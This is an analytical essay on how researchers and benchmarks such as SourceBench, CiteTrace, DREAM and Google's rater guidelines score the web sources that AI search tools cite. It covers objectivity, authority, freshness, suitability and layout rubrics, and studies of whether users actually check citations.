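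Citing respectable types of source also doesn't guarantee that an answer's claims are true. Wilde and colleagues tested four models from spring 2026 and scored their sources out of 100, based on the type of source and whether a state controlled it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best sources, at 81.5, but 41.1% of its answers contained at least one false claim. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 for sources, and only 8.9% of its answers contained a false claim. Claude's answers had more chances to be wrong because they made more claims, but a larger share of those claims was also false, at 4.3% against 0.85%. The automated judge was somewhat too likely to label claims false. The study tested claims in the answers, so the results don't show that official pages are unreliable.

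### Neutral pages or a balanced set

On a debatable question, two neutral overviews could each get 5 for objectivity. Two strong essays would each get 3, the mark for opinion grounded in facts, whether they argued opposite sides or the same one. The marks would therefore hide the most important difference, as they did with the two biographies.

The argument for neutral pages is that many people open one link at most, and someone who opens only one of the essays gets half the debate. But an advocate often makes an argument better than a summary does, and a calm overview can leave out a lot without the reader noticing. An overview plus an essay from each side would probably serve most readers better than only overviews or only essays, but its average score would be about 3.7, compared with 5 for the overviews alone.

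Jin and colleagues' results suggest that neutral pages don't always lead to balanced answers. They used DebateQA's own test to measure how well nine systems' answers to the debate questions covered the range of opinion. GPT-5 cited the most objective pages and had the best coverage, but Grok 4.1 Fast ranked second for objectivity and second-worst for coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-best coverage despite citing the second least objective pages. The objectivity scores are averages over all 100 questions, so scores for the debate questions alone might show a clearer pattern.

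Requiring several viewpoints could do harm on settled questions. A page that gives yoga teachers and doctors equal space on whether yoga detoxifies the body might score higher than a page by a doctor who simply says it doesn't. The shorter version of the rubric in SourceBench's main text is safer because it requires only that a page not push a single agenda.

Wilde and colleagues avoid some of these problems by judging an answer's neutrality in light of the question. Their experts sort each question by type, then apply the rules for that type. If a user asks for the case for one side, a neutral answer provides it. If the question contains a false premise, the answer should correct it. Balance matters mainly for questions about values. The experts agreed fairly well on the verdicts, with an alpha of 0.72, but outsiders can't inspect the full procedure because it is proprietary. A similar rule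 for pages would accept an advocate's essay when the user had asked for one.

Professional product reviews score quite well on SourceBench. The laptop review gets a 4 for objectivity, losing a mark for affiliate links, which pay the site when a reader buys something. Reviews by ordinary buyers might score lower. One that says "Awful keyboard, sent it back!!" risks a 2, because the rubric penalises emotional language and excessive punctuation. The manufacturer's product page, written in calm and slightly promotional prose, could get a 4 like the trenchcoat page, even though the manufacturer has an obvious reason to mislead readers and the buyer has little reason to.

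### Matching the page's purpose to the question

In CiteTrace, Seo and colleagues assess motive more directly. They classify each question by what the user needs and each page by its purpose, then look up the pair in a matrix.

| What the user needs | Promote | Inform | Instruct | Report | Discuss | Opine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| An explanation | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
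| Instructions | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A comparison | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An opinion | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A language model chooses the two labels, and the score is then looked up in the matrix. Eleven of the 30 cells hold a failing score of 1 or 2. For example, someone asked whether probiotics make you less likely to get sick after swimming in dirty water, and Perplexity's Sonar model cited a commercial probiotics blog. The citation got a 1 because the user needed an explanation and the page existed to promote a product.

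The matrix can score honest opinion higher than SourceBench does. An op-ed gets a 5 when the user wants an opinion and a 1 when the user wants a fact, while SourceBench would give it a 3 for objectivity in both cases. Product reviews don't benefit, though, because the model's instructions classify them as opinion, and opinion and promotion both score 3 when the user wants a comparison. For someone choosing a laptop, an independent review therefore scores the same as the manufacturer's sales page. Seo and colleagues justify the 3 for opinion by saying that it is subjective and lacks shared criteria, but that description fits poorly when a reviewer tests every laptop in the same lab.

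The matrix also doesn't account for the subject of the page, so an encyclopedia article on trench warfare would get a 5 for a factual question about trenchcoats. CiteTrace's fidelity score might still catch the mistake, but the matrix can't replace a measure of relevance.

To validate the matrix, ten researchers in information retrieval and library science independently rated all 30 cells. None of the matrix's scores differed from their consensus by two points or more, and only four differed by one. The reliability of their ratings was 0.916, where 1 is perfect, but that figure describes the average of all ten. A standard formula gives the reliability of a single expert:

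r₁ = r₁₀ / (10 − 9r₁₀) = 0.916 / (10 − 8.244) ≈ 0.52

So the average is stable, but individual experts disagreed quite often about which purposes suit which questions. They also rated the pairings without looking at real pages, so their ratings can't show whether the model labels pages correctly. To test that, the team compared the model's purpose labels with those of three people on 200 samples. The model's label matched the majority's 88.5% of the time.

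Only 5.1% of CiteTrace's citations failed on this dimension, compared with 27.1% for unsuitable types of source and 30.6% for fidelity. The matrix explains much of the difference. A page that informs never scores below 3, whatever the question, and the model gave that label to 73.1% of citations, so those could not fail. About 19% of the rest did. The ten models also differ little in their overall failure rates, which range from 3.5% to 6.0%.

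The result depends heavily on the "inform" label, which the model seems to apply too often. Seo and colleagues define an informing page as one with no commercial incentive, but they left that condition out of the model's instructions. Company pages make up 21.1% of the citations, yet the model labelled only 2.5% of all citations as promotional. Some of this gap is reasonable, since a company's software manual does inform. But the model also gave the "inform" label to a fitness app's marketing blog, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had cited to explain why people should avoid exercise after giving blood. The blog failed only on CiteTrace's suitability score. It got a 5 for alignment and another 5 for fidelity, because the answer repeated it almost word for word.

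## Scoring who stands behind the page: authority, authorship, ownership and date

A marketing blog can explain a medical rule accurately and still be a poor source, because its owner wants to sell something. A grader therefore has to check who is behind the text. Four of SourceBench's eight scores cover this, and Jin and colleagues define the marks roughly as follows.

| Score | Domain authority | Author accountability | Ownership transparency | Freshness |
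|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Government, university, major news outlet or brand over ten years old | Named author with a verifiable biography and credentials, such as an MD | Address, phone number, and clear leadership or funding | Dated within the past 6–12 months |
| 4 | Established commercial brand or niche expert | Named staff writer or reputable group | Clear "About" page with named leaders, but no address | One to two years old but still valid |
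| 3 | Working blog or small business with no known reputation | "Admin" or "Team" | Contact form and a vague "About" page | Undated, perhaps with references to older products |
| 2 | Content farm or clickbait network | No author where readers would expect one | No information about the owner | Clearly obsolete |
| 1 | Known scam or disinformation site | Fake person or AI-generated face | Signs of a shell company or deliberate hiding | Over ten years old and wrong as a result |

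Three of the rules are mechanical. Any .gov or .edu site gets a 5 for domain authority. A page with no ownership information loses marks for ownership. A page updated within a year of January 2026, the date the judge works from, gets a 5 for freshness. Only the freshness rule appears in the LLM judge's instructions as printed in the paper, so it isn't clear whether the judge applied the other two.

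### Where the rules misfire

The .gov and .edu rule works well for a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health. But it would also give a 5 to a student's old homework on a university's site, or to a casino advertisement that a spammer had planted on the university's server. Elsewhere, though, the rubric gives a 2 for "parasite SEO", which means using a respected site's reputation to get a page into search results. The rule also favours American institutions, which use nearly all the .gov and .edu addresses. Britain's National Health Service (nhs.uk) and the World Health Organization (who.int) get a 5 only if the judge recognises them.

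The rubric cites Google's guidelines for its human search raters, which stress research into a site's reputation, such as reviews and awards. The judge's instructions don't tell it to look anything up, so for most sites it presumably relies on what it learned about their reputation in training, which puts good sites that few people write about at a disadvantage. The levels also overlap, because many shops are both a "brand over ten years old" (5) and an "established commercial brand" (4). In the worked examples, the fact-checking site PolitiFact gets a 4, even though it has been running since 2007.

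A more basic problem with the ownership penalty is that SourceBench collects the cited page, while sites usually put their address and the names of their leaders on a separate "About" page. The judge may be able to supply these details from memory for a national newspaper, but probably not for a small clinic. A score of 5 also requires an address and a phone number, which is reasonable for a company but less so for a nurse who blogs from home.

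The authorship criterion works poorly on institutional pages, which often have no named author because the institution itself takes responsibility. The rubric allows for this by letting a reputable group get a 4, as the Apache Foundation does for its Mahout manual, and by taking off marks for a missing name only "where expected". But the shorter version in the paper's main text lists missing author information alongside fabricated authors as grounds for a 1. The difference could affect many pages, since most of the health pages that ChatGPT cites name no author.

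No freshness level describes a page from 2021 that is still correct, because it is too old for a 4, has a date, and isn't obsolete. In one worked example, a page from the site Democracy In Action gets a 2, and the only reason given is the year, 2021. An undated page on yoga gets a 3. The owner of an accurate page from 2021 could therefore raise its score by deleting the date.

Updating the date would work even better. Under the rubric, a page first published in 2012 and updated in 2025 gets a 5. That score is fair if someone checked the whole page in 2025, but the date may also change when someone fixes a typo.

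The judge also did worst on freshness. Its marks differed from the human graders' by an average of 0.91 points on the 45 test pages, compared with 0.56 for relevance, the next worst. This error could explain why freshness has almost no correlation with the other seven scores, since a noisy measure would correlate weakly with everything else. Jin and colleagues conclude from the weak correlation that the systems treat a page's age as separate from its quality.

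The scores for site, author and owner tend to rise and fall together, especially those for site and owner. A famous institution therefore gets credit three times for what is partly the same quality, and these three scores make up almost a third of the weighted total.

### Checking for old facts instead of old dates

A better test of freshness would look for facts that have changed. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the long reports that AI research agents write. A model with web search finds out what a current answer should contain and turns each point into a yes-or-no question. For a query about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one question is whether the report gives 23 January 2026 as the deadline for selling the American business.

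In a test on 20 fast-changing topics, reports based on current information scored an average of 79.4 out of 100. Reports limited to information from before January 2025 scored 44.8, and those limited to before January 2024 scored 22.3.

A grader could ask the same kind of question about a cited page. This would catch an old article with a new date without marking down an old biography of Claude Shannon. The drawback is that someone would have to research every question before grading could start, and repeat the research as the facts change.

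### What health pages disclose

In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) recorded which of these signals appear on cited pages. On 11 January 2026 they put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and asked for sources with links. They coded 615 sources, mostly with an automated pipeline built on Claude. Their framework groups 11 signals under four questions: who wrote the page, who published it, how it was vetted, and how AI finds it.

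The fourth question differs from the others because its signals mostly measure visibility. They include schema markup, the hidden labels that help software read a page, and scores from Moz, a search-marketing company. Moz's "Domain Authority" (median 89 out of 100) has the same name as SourceBench's metric but doesn't measure whether a site is trustworthy.

Most of the sources (64.7%) named no author, and only 7.0% gave an author with full credentials. About 61% listed no references, and 70.4% did not state that a medical professional had reviewed the content. These figures are less alarming when considered alongside who published the pages.

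| Publisher | Share of citations | Dated 2024–2026 | States a medical review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 30.6% | 41.0% | 49.5% |
| Government | 19.3% | 50.4% | 13.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% | 18.4% | 71.1% |
| Professional practices | 11.9% | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% | 2.9% | 11.4% |

Peer-reviewed journals score worst on date and poorly on medical review. Only one of the roughly 35 journal sources had a recent date, but a good clinical study can stay useful for decades. Because other researchers review journal articles before publication, journals rarely state that a doctor reviewed the page. Commercial health sites often need to reassure visitors, and 71.1% of their pages mention a medical review. A grader who only counted signals could rank a supplement company's page above a study that the page misquotes.

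The signals are more useful for comparing pages of the same type. If one commercial health page names the doctor who reviewed it and another doesn't, the first is probably the better choice. The date and the review statement help very little in choosing between a journal article and a clinic's website.

### Ready-made ratings for whole websites

Many researchers avoid grading pages at all and look up a rating for the site. Media Bias/Fact Check, which Vykopal and colleagues used to compare chat assistants, is a common choice. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, used it to rate the sources behind AI Overviews, and describe how it works. It covers more than 9,200 media sources and combines four things into a rating for factual reporting:

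- failed fact checks (40%)
- quality of sourcing (25%)
- transparency (25%)
- one-sidedness (10%)

The rating is hard to fake because it gives a large weight to failed fact checks, which come from outside the site. But a little-known site that fact-checkers have never looked at has no failed checks to count against it.

Media Bias/Fact Check also sorts sites into high, medium and low credibility, but Aral and colleagues merged the medium and low groups into one they called "low credibility". This puts an outlet that isn't open enough about its funding in the same group as one that promotes conspiracy theories, so readers may think the outlets counted as "low credibility" are worse, as a group, than they are.

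Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used a finer scale called PC1. It covers 11,520 domains and runs from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.000, the New York Times at 0.859 and Facebook at 0.407. The name stands for first principal component, a standard way to combine several sets of ratings into one number. For a site d, the basic calculation is

PC1(d) = w₁z₁(d) + w₂z₂(d) + … + wₖzₖ(d)

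where each z is the site's rating in one of the k sets, put on a common scale, and each w is the weight of that set. The method chooses the weights so that the result spreads the sites out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Rating sets that agree with one another get large weights, and a set that disagrees with the rest gets a small one. The final number is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

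PC1 therefore measures what expert and crowd ratings of news sites have in common. Combining the ratings evens out one rater's quirks, but not a bias that all the raters share. It's also hard to say what the 0.141 difference in PC1 between Reuters and the New York Times means for any particular article.

Before a study can use a rating, it has to match each cited address to a rated site. Xu and colleagues do this in three steps:

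1. Look for the longest rated address that matches the start of the link. Facebook's news section has its own rating of 0.833, so a link there doesn't get Facebook's 0.407.
2. If there is none, look for the exact host name, ignoring "www".
3. If that fails, remove one part at a time from the front of the host name. A link to en.wikipedia.org then gets the rating for wikipedia.org.

The third step can give a page the rating of a site that may have had little to do with it. This is harmless for the English edition of Wikipedia, but a company that hosts blogs may give each customer a separate subdomain, and all of them would get the company's rating. The same problem arises on platforms where many people publish under one domain. YouTube was the most cited host in Xu and colleagues' data, at 5.5% of AI Overview citations, and it hosts both university lectures and videos promoting miracle cures.

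### Pages without a rating

Many cited pages have no score in the rating dataset being used. Aral and colleagues found a Media Bias/Fact Check rating for only 18.7% of AI Overview references, and Xu and colleagues found a PC1 score for 60.4%.

PC1's list is only about a quarter longer, so length alone can't explain the difference. The choice of questions probably matters more. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sports, which often lead to news sites. Aral and colleagues used a broader mix of everyday questions, which lead to more shops, manuals and hospitals. A list of news media mostly leaves these out.

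Coverage also varies by subject in Xu and colleagues' data. Going by their counts, about 75% of the references on science had a score, but only about a third of those on travel and games did. The unrated pages were mostly on social platforms and brands' own sites, such as the National Football League's, so they aren't a random sample of all the references.

The missing ratings could change the average considerably. The rated AI Overview references had an average PC1 score of 0.732. The average for all references would be 0.604 × 0.732 ≈ 0.44 if every unrated page deserved a 0, and about 0.84 if every one deserved a 1. Neither extreme is likely, but the true average could easily differ from the published one by 0.1, which is nearly as large as the differences these studies report. Researchers should publish the coverage with every average and, where possible, grade a sample of the unrated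 pages by hand.

The choice of rating set can also matter. Xu and colleagues used four sets to compare AI Overviews' sources with the full first page of ordinary results, and AI Overviews' sources scored better on three sets but not on the fourth.

### Asking a model to rate the site

A language model can give every site a score, which solves the coverage problem. In DREAM, Ben Avraham and colleagues reduce each link in a report to its root domain, so that an article in *Nature* becomes nature.com, and remove duplicates. A model then scores each domain from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9–10, established news organisations 7–8, ordinary commercial sites 4–6, and social media and unverified blogs 1–3. The report's score is the average, divided by ten:

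DA = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / 10n

Here n is the number of different domains, and each S is one domain's score.

Counting each domain once can hide what a report mainly relies on. A report that cites a journal's site (9 out of 10) twenty times and a blog (2 out of 10) once scores (9 + 2) / 20 = 0.55. A report that cites the blog twenty times and the journal once gets the same score. Averaging over links instead would give 0.87 and 0.23, which describes the two reports much better.

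The scores also depend on the model's general impression of a site. When Ben Avraham and colleagues used other models as judges, the ranking of three research agents stayed the same on every metric except writing quality. But models trained on similar text may misjudge the same sites, and the team compared other parts of DREAM with human judgment, not these scores.

### Why a blog can pass for cooking and fail for medicine

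DREAM's scale, PC1 and SourceBench's domain score each give a site one rating, regardless of the page's topic. That works for a scam site, which is a bad source on every topic, but not for a programming forum, which may be a good source on code and a bad one on chest pain.

For CiteTrace, Seo and colleagues drew up a matrix of ten subjects by six types of publisher. As with their purpose matrix, a language model chooses the labels, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure.

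| Subject of the page | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Education | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Technical | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Social and professional | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
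| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A blog gets a 1 for medicine because nobody with clinical training has to check it and a mistake can injure someone. It gets a 4 for everyday life, which includes cooking, because a mistake there does less harm. Readers can also safely test a recipe at home, unlike a drug dose.

In medicine, companies score slightly higher than blogs because regulators require them to disclose some information, though they also want to sell their products. In finance, companies score 3 because disclosure rules cover documents such as annual reports.

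To check the scores, Seo and colleagues recruited 100 experts, ten for each subject, and had each one score the six types of publisher in that subject. The experts were professionals or researchers in the field for the first seven subjects and graduate-level researchers for the last three. Every score in the matrix differed from the experts' consensus by less than two points.

The median reliability of the ten-person averages was 0.958. This implies a reliability of about 0.70 for a single expert, by the same formula that gave 0.52 for the purpose matrix. Experts seem to agree more about who is credible than about which purposes suit which questions. The task was probably also easier, since few doctors would hesitate to rate a health agency above an anonymous blog.

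No expert compared one subject with another. The claim that a blog is better for cooking than for medicine combines the opinions of two separate groups, who may have used the scale differently. That difference probably doesn't explain a gap of three points between subjects, but it might explain a gap of one point.

Some scores look wrong. The "company" type includes product documentation, so a software company's manual for its own program gets a 3, while a forum post about the program gets a 5. Seo and colleagues argue that official documentation can lag behind practice. That lag often matters when someone is fixing an obscure error, but the manual is usually the better source for what a command is supposed to do.

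The bottom three rows contain no failing scores, so a page on those subjects can't fail. "Everyday life" includes do-it-yourself work, so a blog with dangerous advice about house wiring could pass with a 4. When a page fits more than one subject, the label can also decide whether it passes. If a mechanic's blog explains why a bicycle chain slips, the model could reasonably label it "technical", which includes mechanics, or "everyday life", which includes hobbies and sports. The page would fail with a 2 under the first label and pass with a 4 under the second.

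A more serious flaw is that the rows describe the subject of the cited page, while the stakes depend on the question. Suppose someone asks whether fish oil is safe during pregnancy, and the answer cites a recipe blog that mentions fish oil in passing. If the model labels the blog as cooking, the blog gets a 4 for suitability, although the user asked a medical question. Choosing the row by the question's subject would fix this, as would scoring the page under both subjects and using the lower score.

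Any such scheme must also classify Wikipedia, and the three studies that do so disagree. Jacques and colleagues count it among established institutional sources, which supplied 75.7% of the health citations in their study, or 65.0% without Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues exclude it from user-generated content because its community enforces editorial policies. Seo and colleagues group it with forums, so a carefully referenced Wikipedia article about a disease scores 1.

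Suitability and SourceBench's page signals would work better together. An author score could separate the careful doctor's blog from the reckless one, but it can't show that a well-known food writer is a poor source on heart disease. The matrix could show this because its row depends on the question. One option is to take a starting score from the matrix, then adjust it by a point or two when there is strong evidence about the author or about the sources the page cites.

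### Signals that a website can fake

A website's owner controls most of what these rubrics measure. The owner can change a date, invent a doctor, or rent an office address. SourceBench asks for a "verifiable" biography, but the judge's instructions include no step for verifying one. The judge also works from text and metadata, so it would have trouble spotting an AI-generated face, which is supposed to get a score of 1.

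Owners have a reason to do this, because companies already sell advice on getting pages into AI answers. Jacques and colleagues warn that these efforts can promote sources regardless of medical merit.

This example compares a page created to promote an invented medical concept with the bicycle mechanic's honest explanation of why a chain slips. The marks are estimates based on the rubrics, assuming the judge doesn't recognise the fraud.

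| Metric | Planted page | Mechanic's page |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 3 |
| Objectivity | 5 | 5 |
| Freshness | 5 (new date) | 3 (no date) |
| Author | 5 (invented doctor) | 4 (real name) |
| Ownership | 5 (rented address) | 2 (nothing listed) |
| Domain authority | 3 | 3 |
| Layout | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted score out of 100 | 89.5 | 76.8 |

The planted page scores slightly higher than 89.1, the average for pages that GPT-5 cites. Its 12.6-point lead over the mechanic's page comes entirely from the date, the biography and the address, and is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the twelve systems in SourceBench. A few links to government sites might raise its accuracy mark to 5 as well.

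An invented concept is a good test of this weakness because no genuine page exists to contradict the planted one. AI search tools have failed on invented concepts even without a planted page. Aral and colleagues recount that Perplexity and the Arc search engine confidently described a fictitious "Jevin's theory of social echoes", with graphs and bogus references.

The other methods also have weaknesses. A new site won't be on a list such as PC1, so a study that leaves out unrated pages wouldn't count it. CiteTrace's "official" type includes nonprofits, so a supplement seller who set up a convincing "Institute for Marine Nutrition" might get a 5 for medicine, while an honest company page gets a 2. A bad page on an established site can also receive the site's good rating, as with the casino advertisement on the university's server.

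AI-generated text makes planting easier, since one person can now fill a site in an afternoon. Jacques and colleagues ran their 615 health sources through Originality.ai, a commercial detector. It could classify only 305 of them and labelled 22.6% of those, about 69 pages, as AI-derived. The share for the whole sample could be from 11%, if none of the unclassified pages were AI-written, to 62%, if all of them were. Detectors also make mistakes, and the plain, repetitive style of many health pages may make errors more likely.

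Even a correct label saying whether AI or a human wrote a page wouldn't show whether the page is good. A hospital might use AI to draft a leaflet that its doctors then check, and a human copywriter might make up claims about fish oil. SourceBench has no rule against AI-written text, which seems right. The score should depend on whether a real person or institution checked the page and will answer for its mistakes.

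A grader could check a page's author, owner and date against records the site doesn't control. They could look up a doctor in a medical register and an owner in a company register, and compare the page with archived copies to see whether anything changed besides the date. This would be too slow for every page in SourceBench, but practical for a sample of high-scoring pages from unfamiliar sites, especially on medicine, law and finance.

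## Scoring pages for the person who has to check them

Jin and colleagues say they designed SourceBench for what they call the human verifier, someone who has read an AI answer and is checking a page it links to. After reading an answer about fish oil, this person might spend a minute on the linked page, whereas a grader can spend an hour looking up a doctor in a medical register.

They argue that a citation should let a person check an AI answer, which can be wrong without looking wrong. The link helps only if the person can find the right passage and decide whether to believe it before losing patience. Suppose two pages contain the same correct sentence about how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil. On the first, the sentence is near the top, under a recent date. On the second, the reader has to close two pop-ups, scroll past an autoplaying video, and guess whether the figure is from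 this year or 2009. Both pages are accurate, but the second is a bad citation because the reader may give up before checking the answer.

AI companies could easily miss this problem. Search tools usually give the model a page's text, so the pop-ups get in the way of only the human reader. A company that grades its answers by correctness alone won't notice them.

It's a good argument, but SourceBench follows it only partway. Someone checking an answer already has a claim and wants to know whether it's true. SourceBench's relevance score measures how well a page would serve someone who arrived with the original question. A long buying guide might suit a laptop shopper well but still be a slow place to check one sentence about battery life. SourceBench doesn't use the answer's text, so it can't account for which sentence the reader wants to check. It is also lenient about missing dates.

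### Marks for layout

Layout is the metric that follows most directly from the argument.

| Score | Layout |
|---|---|
| 5 | No intrusive advertisements, and easy to skim |
| 4 | Banners or sidebars that don't block the content |
| 3 | Videos that play by themselves, footers that stay on the screen, or heavy use of advertisements and sales links |
| 2 | Pop-ups that the reader has to dismiss, or fake articles at the bottom of the page |
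| 1 | Overlays, a broken layout or malicious redirects |

The LLM judge works from extracted text, so it looks for traces of clutter such as the word "advertisement" or repeated links to Amazon. This seems to make it harsher than the table. One of its worked examples gives a 2 to a page about yoga and detoxification from the health site Healthgrades for repeated menu items such as "Find a Doctor" and "Sign In". The example doesn't mention any pop-ups or fake articles. A yoga page in another set of examples, probably the same one, gets a 5 for both its author and its owner.

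Dropping from 5 to 2 on layout lowers a page's score by 6.3 points out of 100. This matters for the rankings because, for ten of the twelve systems, layout is the lowest of the eight average scores.

The metric is also biased against sites that depend on advertising, and this bias has little to do with checking. Advertising pays for a lot of independent journalism and reviewing. A laptop manufacturer's product page doesn't need advertisements because it is itself an advertisement. The manufacturer could easily get a 5 while an ad-funded reviewer like PCMag gets a 2.

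Jin and colleagues' second justification for the metric is that crowded pages tend to be worse in other ways. That may be true, but the paper has a question mark where the citation should be.

### Google's two ratings

SourceBench's relevance scale uses the same labels as the manual for the people who rate Google's search results. The current edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025 and has 182 pages. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google put the number of raters at about 16,000 in 2023, all employed by outside contractors.

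The raters give two separate ratings. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its own purpose, and raters must ignore the query when they give it. Needs Met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, measures how well a result helps someone who typed a particular query. In one example, someone asks how many octaves a guitar has, and the result gives the number for a piano. The piano page deserves a Page Quality rating between Medium+ and High, but the result's Needs Met rating is still Fails to Meet.

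Some Needs Met examples come close to the human verifier argument. One page contains the length of the film *Oppenheimer*, but only in a quote from an actor who thinks it's almost three hours. The page gets the lowest rating because the reader can't be confident in the answer. On another page, a reader could work out which county Monmouth, Illinois, is in, but only from passing remarks about a local college. That page is trustworthy and accurate but gets Slightly Meets, the second-lowest rating.

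Although the labels match, the definitions don't.

| Label | Google's raters | SourceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The one specific result that nearly everyone wants | Full, direct answer with no more searching needed |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful | Highly relevant, but lacks minor details or is slightly outdated |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful | On topic, but misses the specific intent |
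| Slightly Meets | Less helpful, or helpful only for an unlikely reading of the query | Matches keywords, but misses the main question |
| Fails to Meet | Useless to nearly everyone | Irrelevant, in the wrong language or broken |

Google reserves its top rating for queries with a single right result, such as a particular website or a simple fact, and tells raters that most queries can't have a top-rated result. No page about short trenchcoats under $50 could get that rating, although a good one could get full marks from SourceBench. A slightly outdated page can still get SourceBench's second-highest score, but Google doesn't allow its second-highest rating, Highly Meets, for a page with outdated or inaccurate information.

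More importantly, Google's raters and SourceBench treat a page with one serious fault differently. Google's raters first check whether a page is deceptive or harmful. If it is, they rate it Lowest, however good the rest of it looks. A single milder fault is enough for a rating of Low. SourceBench averages its marks, so good marks can make up for a terrible one. A page with dangerous false claims and full marks for everything else would get 87.4 out of 100, higher than the average for eleven of the twelve systems. An accurate page with pop-ups and no date, but full marks otherwise, would get 89.5, only about two points more, although its faults are merely annoying.

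Google is also more relaxed about advertisements. Its raters have to turn off their ad blockers to see the page as ordinary visitors do, but advertisements alone don't count against a page. A single pop-up with a clear close button isn't a serious problem either. The Low rating is for pages that make the content hard to use, for example with advertisements that follow the reader down the page and are difficult to close. Google makes most of its money from advertising, so it has an interest in being lenient. Still, its standard seems about right for someone checking a fact, since closing one pop-up takes a second.

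### What people do with the links

The human verifier argument assumes that people check, and the evidence suggests that they seldom do. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment run in March 2024 with 303 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were limited to three sentences and had no links, one link or five, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links to the top Google results for the answer's text, and others got random links from other people's questions.

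Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One link raised trust a little, and adding four more made no significant difference.

Ding and colleagues also say that links raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this less well. In their regression, links add 0.39 points and making them random subtracts 0.27, so random links score only about 0.13 points higher than no links. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.2 points. The true margin is probably wider, because they analyzed ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

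Ding and colleagues counted even holding the mouse over a link to see its address as a check. By this generous definition, participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or 9.8%. About 42% of those who saw links checked at least once. Most people therefore seem to know what the links are for, but use them only occasionally.

People who checked an answer trusted it less. Checking may lower trust, or people may check when they already have doubts. The experiment can't separate the two, because participants chose when to check.

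Data on clicks suggest the same reluctance. Aral and colleagues cite a July 2025 Pew analysis of how Americans use Google, which found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when there was none. These figures don't include clicks on the summary's own links, so they don't directly measure how often people check a summary. The comparison also isn't an experiment, and Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway.

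### What people prefer

A larger study looked at which answers people like. For seven weeks in spring 2025, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, let the public put any question to two unnamed models, most of them with web search, and vote for the better answer. The team collected 12,652 votes and estimated how features of the answers were related to winning. In simplified form, their model is

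P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, x is the normalised difference between the answers on some feature, and β is how strongly that feature goes with winning. For the number of links, β was 0.209. Between two equally strong models, an answer that was one unit ahead on this measure would win about 55% of the time.

In about 800 conversations, the team also used a language model to check whether the linked pages supported the claims beside them. The β was 0.29 for supporting links and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Links to pages that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters therefore favoured answers with irrelevant links almost as much as answers with supporting ones. The study is correlational, so the links may not have caused this preference. An answer with many loosely related links might also be more thorough in other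 ways.

Voters tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community platforms such as Substack, and social media such as TikTok. They also tended to prefer answers that didn't cite Wikipedia. These effects were small, with β between 0.06 and 0.07 in absolute value, but they are still a problem for scoring sources by popularity, because a model could gain votes by citing TikTok instead of Wikipedia.

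### Liking a page and relying on it

These results support the main objection to user-centred scoring, that readers' preferences are a poor guide to reliability. If voters can't tell a supporting link from an irrelevant one, a benchmark that matches their preferences will reward links whether or not they support the answer.

Readers' preferences still have some value. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons, and excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The dislike of Wikipedia also makes sense for someone who wants to check a claim quickly. When the team looked at losing answers that cited it, they found that the articles were often long and broad, or too old for a question about current events.

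Defenders of SourceBench can also reply that it scores accuracy and layout separately rather than asking readers what they like, so anyone who thinks layout is trivial can ignore that score. But a reliable page is of little use to a reader who can't find the relevant passage. Checking links may also have helped participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment. When they checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without links, though some of them may have been suspicious from the start. If clutter stops people from checking, reducing it would help protect them from giving answers extra credit for irrelevant links.

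I find this reply convincing as a reason to measure layout, but not as a reason to average it with accuracy.

### Reading the page or leaving it

An easy-to-read page helps readers catch only the mistakes they can find by reading it. A tidy layout makes it easier to spot where an answer misquotes the page, but readers may have to check other sources to learn that the page itself is wrong.

Google requires its raters to research a site's reputation in every Page Quality task, because a page can look excellent and still be a scam. The manual tells raters to search for the site's name while excluding its own pages, as in "ibm -site:ibm.com" for IBM. They then look for news articles, expert recommendations and independent reviews. For medical or financial pages, they should rely on the opinions of experts in the field.

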